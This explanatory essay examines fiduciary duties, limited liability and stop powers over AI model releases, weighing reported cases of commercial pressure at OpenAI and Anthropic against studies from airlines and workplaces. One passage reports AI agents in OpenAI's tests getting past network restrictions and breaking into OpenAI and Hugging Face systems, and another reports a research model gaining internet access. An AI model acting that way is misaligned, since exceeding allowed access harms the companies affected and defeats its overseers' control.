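# Fiduciary duties toward safety and split authority over AI releases

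## Who decides to release an AI model, and what a fiduciary duty is

An AI company releases a model (the trained system behind a product such as a chatbot) when it makes the model available to the public, to selected customers or to its own staff. Safety testing before a release takes time, and a company that waits may lose sales, investors or its lead over a rival. Fiduciary duties toward safety and split authority are two proposals to stop companies from basing release decisions on that pressure alone. Fiduciary law governs people who hold power on behalf of others. A fiduciary duty toward safety would require the heads of AI companies to weigh the risk to outsiders, or even to put it ahead of profit. Under split authority, a release needs the consent of two or more parties who do not answer to one another. Both proposals build on ordinary company law, mostly that of Delaware, the US state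 under whose law OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, have organised their businesses.

### How a company reaches a release decision

In a traditional company, the shareholders choose the board of directors. According to *Functions And Powers Of Directors*, the board appoints the chief executive and other officers, sets policy and oversees the officers' work. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* places a company's business under the direction of its board, unless the charter (the founding document filed with the state) provides otherwise. It also lets the holders of a majority of the voting shares remove directors, in most companies without giving a reason. Although their money is at risk, shareholders do not manage the company themselves, a rule that *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a practice note for lawyers, calls a cardinal precept of Delaware law.

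Directors cannot run a company day by day, so officers make most decisions, usually including whether to release a model. Unlike a merger or charter amendment, a release does not need a shareholder vote. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026) finds that companies make the most consequential choices about AI internally, including those about safety testing and deployment. Even a body called a "board" may consist of executives. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the rules of the Emirati company G42, whose Frontier AI Governance Board has four members, all company officials. Such officials ordinarily answer to a chief executive, who answers to directors, whom the shareholders can replace. Under their voluntary safety policies, companies also define what safety means, judge whether they have met their own standard and interpret the results, according to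 *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026).

### What directors and officers owe

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to use power held on behalf of others in their interest, or for a stated purpose, and not for oneself. In *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Limited* (2025), car buyers argued that dealers who took undisclosed commissions from lenders had acted as the buyers' fiduciaries. The UK Supreme Court disagreed, because a dealer who is plainly trying to make a sale has not undertaken "single-minded loyalty" to the customer. A director, by contrast, owes such loyalty to the company under settled law. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) sets out one common justification for the duty, which is that contracts cannot anticipate every decision. An investor in an AI company, for example, cannot write down in advance which model should wait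 for which test. The duty covers decisions the contract could not specify, and a court can review the conduct afterwards.

In Delaware the duty has two main parts. The duty of loyalty requires directors and officers to act in good faith for the company and to keep their private interests out of its decisions. It also includes a duty of oversight, which requires them to watch for central risks. In *Gantler v. Stephens*, a 2009 case summarised by the law firm Potter Anderson, shareholders of a small bank holding company alleged that its officers had sabotaged a sale of the company, and that most of its directors stood to lose personal income if the sale went through. The Delaware Supreme Court let the claims proceed and held, for the first time, that officers owe the same fiduciary duties as directors. Loyalty also rules out breaking the law for profit, so if a statute required a safety test,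 the duty would forbid skipping it to make money. Without such a statute, the duty of loyalty restricts a release less than one might expect. An executive who holds shares and hurries a model out to raise the share price wants what the other shareholders want, so there is ordinarily no conflict of interest.

The duty of care requires directors to be adequately informed when they make decisions. According to *The Delaware Way*, an official State of Delaware guide, directors must critically examine the information material to a decision, but courts intervene only for gross negligence, which is a drastic departure from what a careful person in that position would do. Approving a release without opening the test report would be an example. According to the H2O casebook *Fiduciary Duties*, Delaware courts police self-dealing vigilantly but have little patience with complaints about honest mistakes.

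This restraint is called the business judgment rule. Courts presume that an informed, good-faith decision by directors without a personal conflict deserves respect, even when it turns out badly. If a board reads a worrying report, questions the safety staff for an afternoon and votes to release a model that then does harm, a court will ordinarily defer to the board's decision.

Many charters also include an exculpation clause, which removes damages for careless decisions. The Delaware Code allows such a clause but keeps liability for disloyalty, bad faith, knowing violations of law and improper personal gain. The directors who never opened the report would then owe no damages. Officers have less protection. Delaware extended exculpation to them only in August 2022, according to California Corporate & Securities Law's *Delaware Now Authorizes Exculpation Of Officers, But On What Basis?*, and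 it does not cover suits on the company's own behalf. A careless chief technology officer can therefore still owe the company damages when careless directors would not, which matters because officers make most release decisions.

A derivative suit is one that a shareholder brings on the company's behalf. It exists because the board normally controls whether the company sues, and boards seldom sue themselves. A person with ten shares could bring one against a chief executive whose reckless release cost the company a large sum, and any damages would go to the company. The Delaware Code requires that the plaintiff held shares at the time of the decision, or inherited them by operation of law from someone who did. H2O's *DGCL § 327* adds that any number of shares is enough. The plaintiff must also have asked the board to act first, or explain in detail why asking would have been pointless. The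 Delaware Court of Chancery (2024) applied this requirement in a suit by the shareholder Mitchell Partners.

Directors owe no fiduciary duty to someone who is injured by the model but owns no shares. That person can sue the company under tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which has a different "duty of care". A company owes this duty to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, as an analysis in Lawfare explains. Harm to outsiders matters in fiduciary law only when the company has to pay for it and the directors should have guarded against that loss. Petrin, in *Corporate Accountability for AI*, describes this indirect connection and finds that courts have so far said almost nothing about AI and fiduciary duties, apart from passing remarks in one case.

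### Two other subjects with the same name

Much writing on "fiduciary" AI is about topics other than release decisions, including what a company owes its users. The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed in 2016 that digital services be "information fiduciaries", with a duty of loyalty to the people whose data they hold. Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized the idea in 2019. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, extends Balkin's idea from data to reliance. Lange argues that a developer owes users loyalty, care, good faith and candour because they come to depend on an AI assistant over months while the developer keeps control of its memory, persona and revisions.

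The other strand concerns how an AI system should behave when it acts for someone. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, would hold chatbots to the standard of a lawyer or an investment manager. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) proposes training AI agents to be loyal to the person they serve, except where that would break the law.

Neither strand covers the decision to release a model. Even if a company were perfectly loyal to every user and its chatbot served each of them faithfully, the model could still help one of them make a weapon, whose victims would be outside both relationships.

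### The delay case

In a hypothetical example of the conflict, a company has finished a model and must decide whether to hold it back for ninety days of further testing. No law requires the delay. All the figures are invented for comparison.

Waiting costs the company $2 billion in lost business and cuts the chance that the model causes a disaster from 1% to 0.3%. The disaster would do $500 billion of damage to outsiders, but the company can lose no more than the $100 billion it is worth. Each expected loss is the loss multiplied by its probability.

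| | Release now | Wait ninety days |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster | 1% | 0.3% |
| Expected harm to outsiders | $5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Shareholders' expected loss from a disaster | $1 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Shareholders' cost of waiting | none | $2 billion |
| Shareholders' total expected cost | $1 billion | $2.3 billion |

The delay costs shareholders $2 billion and is worth $0.7 billion to them, so they are $1.3 billion better off releasing now. It is worth $3.5 billion to outsiders, before counting any compensation for harm. Even if the victims collected the company's entire $100 billion, the delay would still be worth $2.8 billion to them, more than the $2 billion it costs shareholders.

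The directors in the example owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders, and on these numbers the shareholders are better off if the company releases the model. Nobody involved is malicious or careless, and the directors may have read every page of the test report.

### Limited liability and the assumptions behind the gap

The gap comes from limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose only what they invested, even when the company's debts exceed its assets. Without this limit, the owners would face the full $500 billion. The delay would save them $3.5 billion and cost $2 billion, so they would want to wait. In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), Hansmann and Kraakman argued that when possible damages exceed a company's value, its owner has reason to spend too little on precautions and to enter dangerous lines of business that do society more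 harm than good.

Debt makes the problem worse. If secured lenders had a claim on half of the company's $100 billion, shareholders would have only $50 billion to lose, and the delay would be worth $0.35 billion to them. Owners can also put the hazardous activity into a subsidiary with little capital. *Against Limited Liability* (LoPucki, 2026) points out that no general US law requires a company to hold minimum capital or insurance, and lists AI among the technologies whose makers will be unable to pay for the damage they cause.

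The example's result depends on the size of the company, the cost of the delay and the scale of the disaster. Shareholders gain from a delay only if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than the delay costs as a share of what they stand to lose. Here the chance falls by 0.7 percentage points and the delay costs 2% of the company's value, so they lose by waiting. If the delay still cost $2 billion, a company worth more than about $286 billion would choose to wait. Some real developers are larger than that. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* puts a 26% stake in OpenAI at about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company is worth some $500 billion. Such a company could pay for the example's disaster in full. But a larger company probably also forgoes more in ninety days, and a disaster can cost more than any company is worth. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for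 Frontier AI Firms*, uses as a benchmark an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. If a disaster did that much harm and a delay cost a $500 billion company 2% of its value, waiting would reduce outsiders' expected losses by $112 billion, but shareholders would give up $10 billion to avoid $3.5 billion in expected losses.

The example also assumes that a court would hold the company liable and that the victims could prove their case. If either assumption is false, shareholders have even less reason to wait. It treats shareholders as indifferent to risk, which Hansmann and Kraakman consider reasonable for a parent corporation but unrealistic for an individual, so a founder whose whole fortune is in the company might prefer the delay. It ignores the damage a disaster would do to the shareholders' other assets, which would give them more reason to wait. Finally,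 it assumes that rivals do nothing during the ninety days. If a competitor releases an equally dangerous model in that time, outsiders gain less from the delay. According to Friedman, fear of such a release pushes each company to cut corners even if all of them would rather slow down.

The assumption most open to doubt is that everyone knows the probabilities. The delay is worth $2 billion to all parties combined only if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 0.4 percentage points. Safety staff who think the reduction is 0.7 points and executives who think it is 0.3 will disagree about the release even if they have the same values, and an outsider will find it hard to tell their disagreement from a conflict of interest.

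One option is to change the cap itself. Friedman would make the other AI companies pay what the responsible one cannot, and LoPucki would make controlling owners personally liable. Defenders of limited liability include Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, who argued in 1985 that it attracts capital and lets investors spread their money without checking on one another's wealth. Hansmann and Kraakman were sceptical of the rule but conceded that its merits depend on facts that are hard to establish. Even unlimited liability would not cover the largest disasters, because owners can go bankrupt too.

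### Changing the duty or changing the consent

The two remedies discussed here leave the cap in place and try to change the decision itself. The first changes the duties of decision-makers. The law might permit them to count the $3.5 billion, require them to balance it against profit, or bind them to a mission that ranks above profit. (A public benefit corporation, the form that OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted, imposes a duty to balance.) The chief executive would still decide. A court would normally review the decision only afterwards, if someone entitled to sue did so and overcame the business judgment rule. By then the ninety days would have passed, and the disaster might already have happened.

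The second remedy changes whose consent a release needs. It rests on a stop power, a legal right to prevent, delay or reverse a release. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this power from the right to warn, audit or recommend, which is generally all that outside evaluators have today. The holder of a stop power only has to refuse, and does not need to win a lawsuit or prove that anyone acted in bad faith.

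Delaware law leaves room for this. A charter may give some of the board's powers to other people, who then also take on the board's duties under the Delaware Code. Many charter provisions may also depend on an outside body's finding, so a company could in principle bind itself not to release a model before a named tester has reported. Such a right is useful only if someone has a reason to use it. In the delay case, a keyholder (a person or body whose consent the release requires) is of little use if the shareholders can dismiss that keyholder for costing them $2 billion. A keyholder who loses nothing by waiting may refuse too often, so it also matters what duties the keyholder owes.

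## Commercial pressure and safety decisions inside AI companies

In the delay case, a well-informed board with no bad intentions releases a dangerous model because waiting would cost its shareholders money. Most of the public evidence on whether real companies have done the same concerns OpenAI, whose former staff have talked to reporters and testified in court.

A commercial override occurs when someone knows of a serious safety objection and could wait, but releases the model or cuts safety work anyway for commercial reasons. An objection is serious if it comes from someone who knows the subject and it concerns grave harm or a missing check for grave harm. Commercial reasons include sales, investment, the share price and the wish to beat a rival to market. A company can wait unless the law or an emergency forces it to act, even if its own managers have set a launch date.

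### What does not count as an override

A company may fail to notice a risk. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests got past network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July. Managers could not have overridden a safety objection before anyone had raised one. If a manager had earlier refused to pay for better monitoring despite a warning, for example, commercial pressure could still have contributed, but the override would then be that refusal.

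Honest disagreement is harder to distinguish from an override. In the delay case, a chief executive who sincerely thinks that testing would lower the chance of disaster by only 0.3 percentage points can defend releasing now, even if outsiders' interests count in full. One who accepts the safety staff's figure of 0.7 points and releases anyway, because shareholders come out ahead, commits an override. Both have the same memo and make the same decision. A record of when the chief executive formed the estimate, and whether it fell as the launch date approached, could distinguish the two cases.

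A company may also hurry because it thinks a rival is more dangerous. In the delay case, outsiders would be worse off if waiting raised the chance of an equally large disaster from a rival's model by more than 0.7 percentage points. A company that releases for this reason may be wrong about its rival, but it is not putting money first. The test is whether it would still hurry if the rival were just as careful and threatened only to take its customers. Outsiders can rarely find out, since either motive would lead to the same release on the same day.

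### Testing time and computing power at OpenAI

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, one day before Google's developer conference. Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski (2024), in the Washington Post's *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe*, cited unnamed employees who said that leaders had set the date in advance and squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into a single week. Invitations to the launch party went out before the testing began. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team told the Post that a week had been enough time for the tests but was not the best way to do them.

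The Wall Street Journal's *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* (Seetharaman, 2024) added that executives wanted to get ahead of Google. According to Seetharaman's sources, the first results, based on incomplete data, suggested that the model was safe enough, but a later analysis found that it exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. OpenAI's published assessment rated persuasion a "medium" risk, a level at which its rules allowed release.

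Both sides agree that the testing was hurried, and OpenAI could have moved the date. The commercial motive rests on unnamed sources. The largest gap is what the leaders knew. If staff told them before the launch that a week was too short, the episode meets the definition, because shortening the tests was itself a cut in safety work. If the complaints came afterwards, it does not. (The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, also allege in a lawsuit that OpenAI rushed the model's testing.)

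The dispute over computing power concerned safety research that wasn't tied to a product launch. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. Kahn (2024), in Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, cited about half a dozen sources who said that the team never received close to that share and that leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Jan Leike, one of the team's two heads, resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that it had struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had "a lot more to do".

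This comes closer to an override than the GPT-4o launch does, because the leaders who refused the requests must have known about them. But the promise was vague. If the promised computing power had been spread evenly over four years, only about a fifth of it would have been used in the first ten months, and OpenAI never explained how it would count the total. It is also not public what the chips were used for instead. If they served paying customers, the motive was commercial. Training the next model is also commercial in the long run, but a leader might have believed that the research needed a better model to study.

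The third episode involves the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and its main investor, Microsoft, jointly ran to review new models before release. The New York Times' *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (Roose, 2024) reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India through Bing without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, repeated the account under oath in 2026, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. She also said that the model posed no great risk but that skipping the review set a harmful precedent.

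The test went ahead without review, a fact about as well established as any in this record. On the known facts, this was not an override, because nobody had objected to the model and the board had no chance to. A company that skips its reviews will have few recorded objections to override, which may make its record look better.

### Testimony in the Musk trial

The *Musk v. Altman* trial, held in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026, added sworn evidence. Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor, accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying the company's charitable mission. The jury sided with Altman. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports that the judge had told the lawyers this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", so the verdict settles little about safety.

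Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave the most specific testimony. She said that CEO Sam Altman had falsely told her the legal department had exempted a new model from the Deployment Safety Board's review (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). Murati asked the general counsel, Jason Kwon, and found that Kwon's account and Altman's "were not the same thing", according to the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks (2026, *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath that CEO Sam Altman*).

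It is unclear what happened to the model next. TokenFeed's *the ceo of the ai safety company allegedly lied about ai safety*, a summary with little detail, reports that Murati sent it to the board anyway. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that none was required. Molo asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, to assume this was true. Piedmont Exedra reports that Schizer answered that a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct even if the model proved safe. His opinion rested on that assumption, so it is not evidence that the conduct occurred.

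If Murati's account is right, Altman tried to get a model past a safety check, but her account does not include his reason or whether anyone thought the model was dangerous. Altman told the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). OpenAI's position was that Musk sued mainly to weaken a competitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

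Campbell testified that OpenAI had gradually turned from research toward products and that in 2024 it dissolved the team on which she studied the risks of highly capable AI. She told the court that OpenAI's mission would be hard to achieve without such work. Natasha McCauley, one of the directors who voted to fire Altman in November 2023, testified that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Her evidence bears on who can commit an override, because a board that hears only good news cannot knowingly release a dangerous model. In practice, the decision then belongs to whoever controls the information.

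The trial also raised doubts about Musk's own caution. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI argued that Musk had been content with a for-profit company while he expected to control it. An OpenAI employee testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" when challenged over AI safety, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Campbell conceded under questioning that she thought OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI, though she called this speculative. Ambition and the desire for control can override safety objections as easily as profit can, and a duty aimed only at profit would not cover them.

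### Changes to safety policies

A company can also lower its safety standard before a release so that the release complies. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling catastrophic risks. The new version lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger.

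Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. Perrigo (2026) reported in TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* that the new version dropped this unilateral promise. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the magazine that stopping while competitors went ahead would help nobody, and denied that the company was giving in to the market. Anthropic instead promised to publish regular risk reports, and to delay development if it both led the field and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

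Both companies justified the change by what their rivals might do, and neither change concerned an objection to a particular model, so the changes are closer to racing than to an override. They do make future overrides harder to see. Continuing without adequate safeguards would have publicly breached Anthropic's old policy but may be permitted under the new one, so anyone counting breaches would record an improvement even if the company acted the same way.

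### Models and training runs that companies held back

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale because of its skill at hacking. It gave the model to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first. When it announced the programme, Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in free use. The value of the sales it gave up is unknown. About two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that it was putting a model of the same class on general sale, with safeguards that hand some requests to a weaker model.

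Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, though the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. The danger was therefore more than a sales pitch. But the restriction also advertised the model's power and put the model in front of large customers, so the net cost to the company could be well below the lost sales. Even so, the company waited, and this is the nearest real counterpart to the delay case.

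OpenAI has twice paused training, rather than a release. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. From 20 September to 1 October it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a model needs a review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. There is no public figure for what either pause cost. The September pause followed a failure that OpenAI had already seen, and a company has selfish reasons to contain a model that is getting out. The pause is therefore better evidence that managers will stop for a visible problem than that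 they will act on a probable one.

Altman also put off OpenAI's sale of shares to the public. He said OpenAI had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). The delay may have been the costliest of these decisions for staff and investors who hoped to sell. But companies postpone share sales for many reasons, and the only evidence that safety was the reason here is Altman's own statement.

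### The claim that no company can slow down alone

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that the industry must pace the development of its most capable models. Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed it within nine hours. Days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

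According to Rosenbacke and colleagues' summary, the laboratory heads think AI is advancing too quickly and that no company can slow down by itself. Any company can slow its own work, and OpenAI stopped its most advanced training eight days after the essay appeared. But the laboratory heads mean that pausing alone would achieve little, because rivals would carry on and the company would lose its place. Amodei applied this argument to countries, saying that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead China's, or Chinese projects will pull ahead.

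A company that falls behind its competitors also loses commercially, and the sums are large. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news outlet, that Anthropic signed agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. The payment terms are not public, but if the money fell due evenly over ten years, the company would owe about $13 billion every ninety days, whether or not it had a new model to sell. Amodei had acknowledged the commercial pressure in an earlier essay, which called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap", Quartz reported.

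Such statements are easy to make, and these came 51 days before the US midterm elections, while legislators were threatening harsher rules. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their call was a bid to shape regulation in their own favour. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) noted that it was unclear how far the companies would go. But executives rarely volunteer that their industry is moving faster than is safe. The statements are good evidence that the pressure exists and that the people under it feel it, though they do not identify any release that should have been delayed.

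### The amoral drift argument

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, offers an explanation of how a company could put profit first even if its investors had no power to make it do so. The term "amoral drift" comes from a 2017 paper by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about companies with many small shareholders. Suppose a bidder offers to buy such a company and raise its profits by polluting. A shareholder who dislikes pollution will probably sell anyway, because one small holding will not decide the outcome. Directors who want to keep their jobs anticipate such a bid and pollute before one is made. Many directors also believe, wrongly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the law requires them to maximise the share price.

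The usual cure is to take power away from shareholders, and both OpenAI and Anthropic did so when they set up boards or trusts to protect their missions. The Harvard chapter argues that they guarded against the wrong people. Young companies lack the cash to pay top researchers or buy vast amounts of computing power, so they pay partly in equity, a share of future profits. This creates "superstakeholders", who gain from risky growth as investors do and can also cripple the company by leaving. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, most employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, and Altman returned within days. A planned sale of employees' shares was at risk at the time. It later went ahead at a valuation of $80 billion, against $29 billion a year earlier. (The chapter calls this a rise of nearly 300%; it is about 176%.)

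In the delay case, equity does give employees an interest in speed. An employee with $10 million of shares loses $200,000 if the company waits, because the delay reduces the company's value by 2%. Waiting also lowers the chance of a disaster that wipes out the shares, which is worth $70,000 to the employee. The employee is therefore $130,000 better off with an immediate release, while a colleague paid only a salary loses nothing by waiting and keeps a safer job. But many employees have most of their wealth in one company, so its collapse would hurt them more than it would hurt a fund with a hundred holdings, and they or their families could be among the victims.

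It is less clear whether employees act on that interest. The chapter says it "can only speculate" about November 2023. Staff who threatened to leave may have wanted to protect their shares, but they may also have trusted Altman, resented a decision the board barely explained, or feared the company would collapse. Some employees with equity have done the opposite of what the theory predicts. Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement even though refusing put his shares at risk, and Leike and Coxon resigned in protest. Researchers who are hard to replace can threaten to leave over safety as credibly as over money.

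OpenAI is also a doubtful example of drift without investor power. Microsoft was a supplier, as the theory requires, but it was also an investor, and its offer to hire all the employees made their threat to leave credible. The need for capital could explain much of OpenAI's change without any pressure from staff. Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI. The chapter predicts drift at Anthropic too, but has no comparable episode to cite. It also assumes that both companies remain private. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so Hart and Zingales's original worry about scattered shareholders may now apply to it as well.

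As a remedy, the chapter suggests awarding employees more shares if the company meets safety targets and fewer if accidents happen. It acknowledges that whoever measures safety would control everyone's pay, and that shares that vest after three years will not restrain a researcher whose work becomes dangerous in twenty. The chapter also suggests borrowing from investors who accept a low return and whose loans turn into shares if the company abandons its mission. The cash could replace some of the equity in employees' pay. Few investors lend on such terms, especially in the amounts AI companies need.

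A company can drift toward commercial priorities without anyone overriding a safety decision. If it gradually hires people who believe in shipping quickly, and those who disagree leave, fewer people remain to object.

### What case histories leave out

These episodes came to light because someone leaked, resigned or sued. Musk's lawyers chose witnesses who would hurt OpenAI, and reporters look for conflict. A manager who quietly delayed a launch by a month made no news, so the record understates caution. But until May 2024 OpenAI also made departing employees choose between promising not to criticise the company and possibly losing their vested shares, as Piper (2024) revealed in Vox's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*. The record therefore understates overrides of safety concerns as well, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

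The number of overrides would mean little without the number of decisions. Five overrides would be a scandal in twenty releases but might be ordinary human error in two thousand. The public knows roughly how many models each company has released, but not how many met a serious objection or how often the company heeded the objection. OpenAI appears most often in this section, which could be because it is more reckless than its rivals or only because more information leaks from it.

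Good outcomes, such as the absence of a catastrophe from GPT-4o or the Indian test, are also weak evidence that a decision was sound. If each override carried a 1% chance of disaster, as in the delay case, a company could make fifty of them and still have a 60% chance of no disaster.

Companies could supply the missing numbers. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each laboratory record its important decisions before acting on them, including who objected and how the decision-maker answered. Each laboratory would also publish how many decisions it recorded, how many were challenged and how many it stopped. They consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge the most informative. A written answer dated before the release would also help to distinguish an override from an honest disagreement, because it would show what the decision-maker believed about the danger while the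 release could still be delayed.

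## What studies of other industries show about profit and safety

AI companies do not publish how often they override safety objections. A single disaster elsewhere, such as Boeing's 737 MAX crashes, cannot show how Boeing would have behaved under less commercial pressure. Statistics from other industries are better evidence. Airlines report accidents, factories log injuries and hospitals record infections, so researchers can compare many companies, or the same company in easier and harder years. Most such studies find that safety is worse when companies are under more pressure, usually by 5% to 25%. The main exception is American nuclear power plants, where stronger profit incentives did no measurable harm to safety.

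### Companies short of money

A company that is short of cash may put off repairs and training, because they cost money now and the accidents they guard against might never happen. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested this on 35 large US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. Rose compared each airline's accident rate with its operating margin (the share of revenue left after running costs) in the previous year, since an accident itself reduces profits. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the rates of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

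Good management might make an airline both profitable and safe, even if money itself had no effect on safety. To test this, Rose also compared each airline with itself in more and less profitable years. The link between profit and safety was stronger in this comparison, which counts against management as the explanation. The link was clearest among the smaller airlines and absent among the largest, although the estimates were too imprecise to prove that the groups differed. Rose suggested that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the federal regulator may hold them to a stricter standard.

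The main weakness is that accidents are rare. Rose's sample contains roughly 980 accidents over thirty years, about 120 of them fatal, and the basic estimate is barely distinguishable from chance. Rose also found no rise in accident risk after 1978, when the US government stopped controlling fares and routes, so fiercer competition alone did not make flying measurably more dangerous.

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) links the injury logs of 25,380 US workplaces from 2002 to 2009 to the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them. It compares each workplace that appears more than once with itself over time. When the parent company's debt rose by 22 percentage points as a share of its assets, injuries were 5.6% higher the following year, and injuries bad enough to make someone miss a day of work were 6.5% higher.

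A badly run company might both borrow heavily and injure its staff, so debt may not be what causes the injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw say the ideal experiment would give extra money at random to one of two identical companies and compare their injury rates. They looked for events that came close to this. In 2004 a change in tax law let US companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%, so companies with foreign profits gained cash for reasons unrelated to the safety of their factories. Injuries at their workplaces then fell by about 2.4% relative to similar workplaces whose owners had no such profits. Cohn and Wardlaw calculate that the effect would be 8.7% for a more typical change in cash flow.

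The second event was the rise and fall of oil prices, which changed how much oil companies could spend on their other businesses. The third was the credit crisis of 2007 and 2008, which hurt companies whose loans happened to come due then. Scaled the same way, the effects were 8.4% and 11.9%. Both tests are weaker than the first, because the oil sample had only 19 companies and injury rates in the two groups compared for the credit crisis were already diverging before it began. But the three events hit largely different companies, so any other explanation would require the same pattern to have arisen three times by coincidence.

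In contrast, an earlier study by Filer and Golbe (2003) found that companies with more debt had fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw respond that the study's sample was small, and that a company can cut back on safety in ways that injure people without breaking a rule an inspector would cite.

Cohn and Wardlaw also estimate, using many assumptions, that each injury costs the company about $99,000, partly because workers want higher pay for dangerous jobs. If that is roughly right, companies under financial strain cut even safety spending that would have paid for itself. Lenders can add to the strain. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that safety gets worse after a company breaches the terms of a loan and its creditors gain influence over how it is run.

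### Earnings targets and high demand

Companies that are doing well face pressure too. When eBay missed analysts' profit forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent a share, its share price fell 22%. Managers who expect a narrow miss therefore have reason to cut costs or speed up work for a few weeks. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) examines companies that met the forecast or beat it by no more than two cents, on the theory that many of them had cut costs or sped up work to do so.

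*Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* (UCLA Anderson Review) describes a study of 868 companies that used more than 35,000 yearly workplace records from 2002 to 2011. Companies that barely met the earnings forecast had a median of 4.24 injuries per 100 employees, compared with 3.69 at the rest. The two researchers put the difference at roughly 12% in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). Among companies near the forecast, injuries were higher where output per worker had risen and where discretionary spending had fallen.

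Caskey and Ozel could not directly observe the pressure to meet profit forecasts. They inferred it from how close profits came to the forecasts, but companies that come close may differ from others in ways their accounts do not show. Companies also do not publish what they spend on safety, so the researchers used a broad category of spending as a stand-in.

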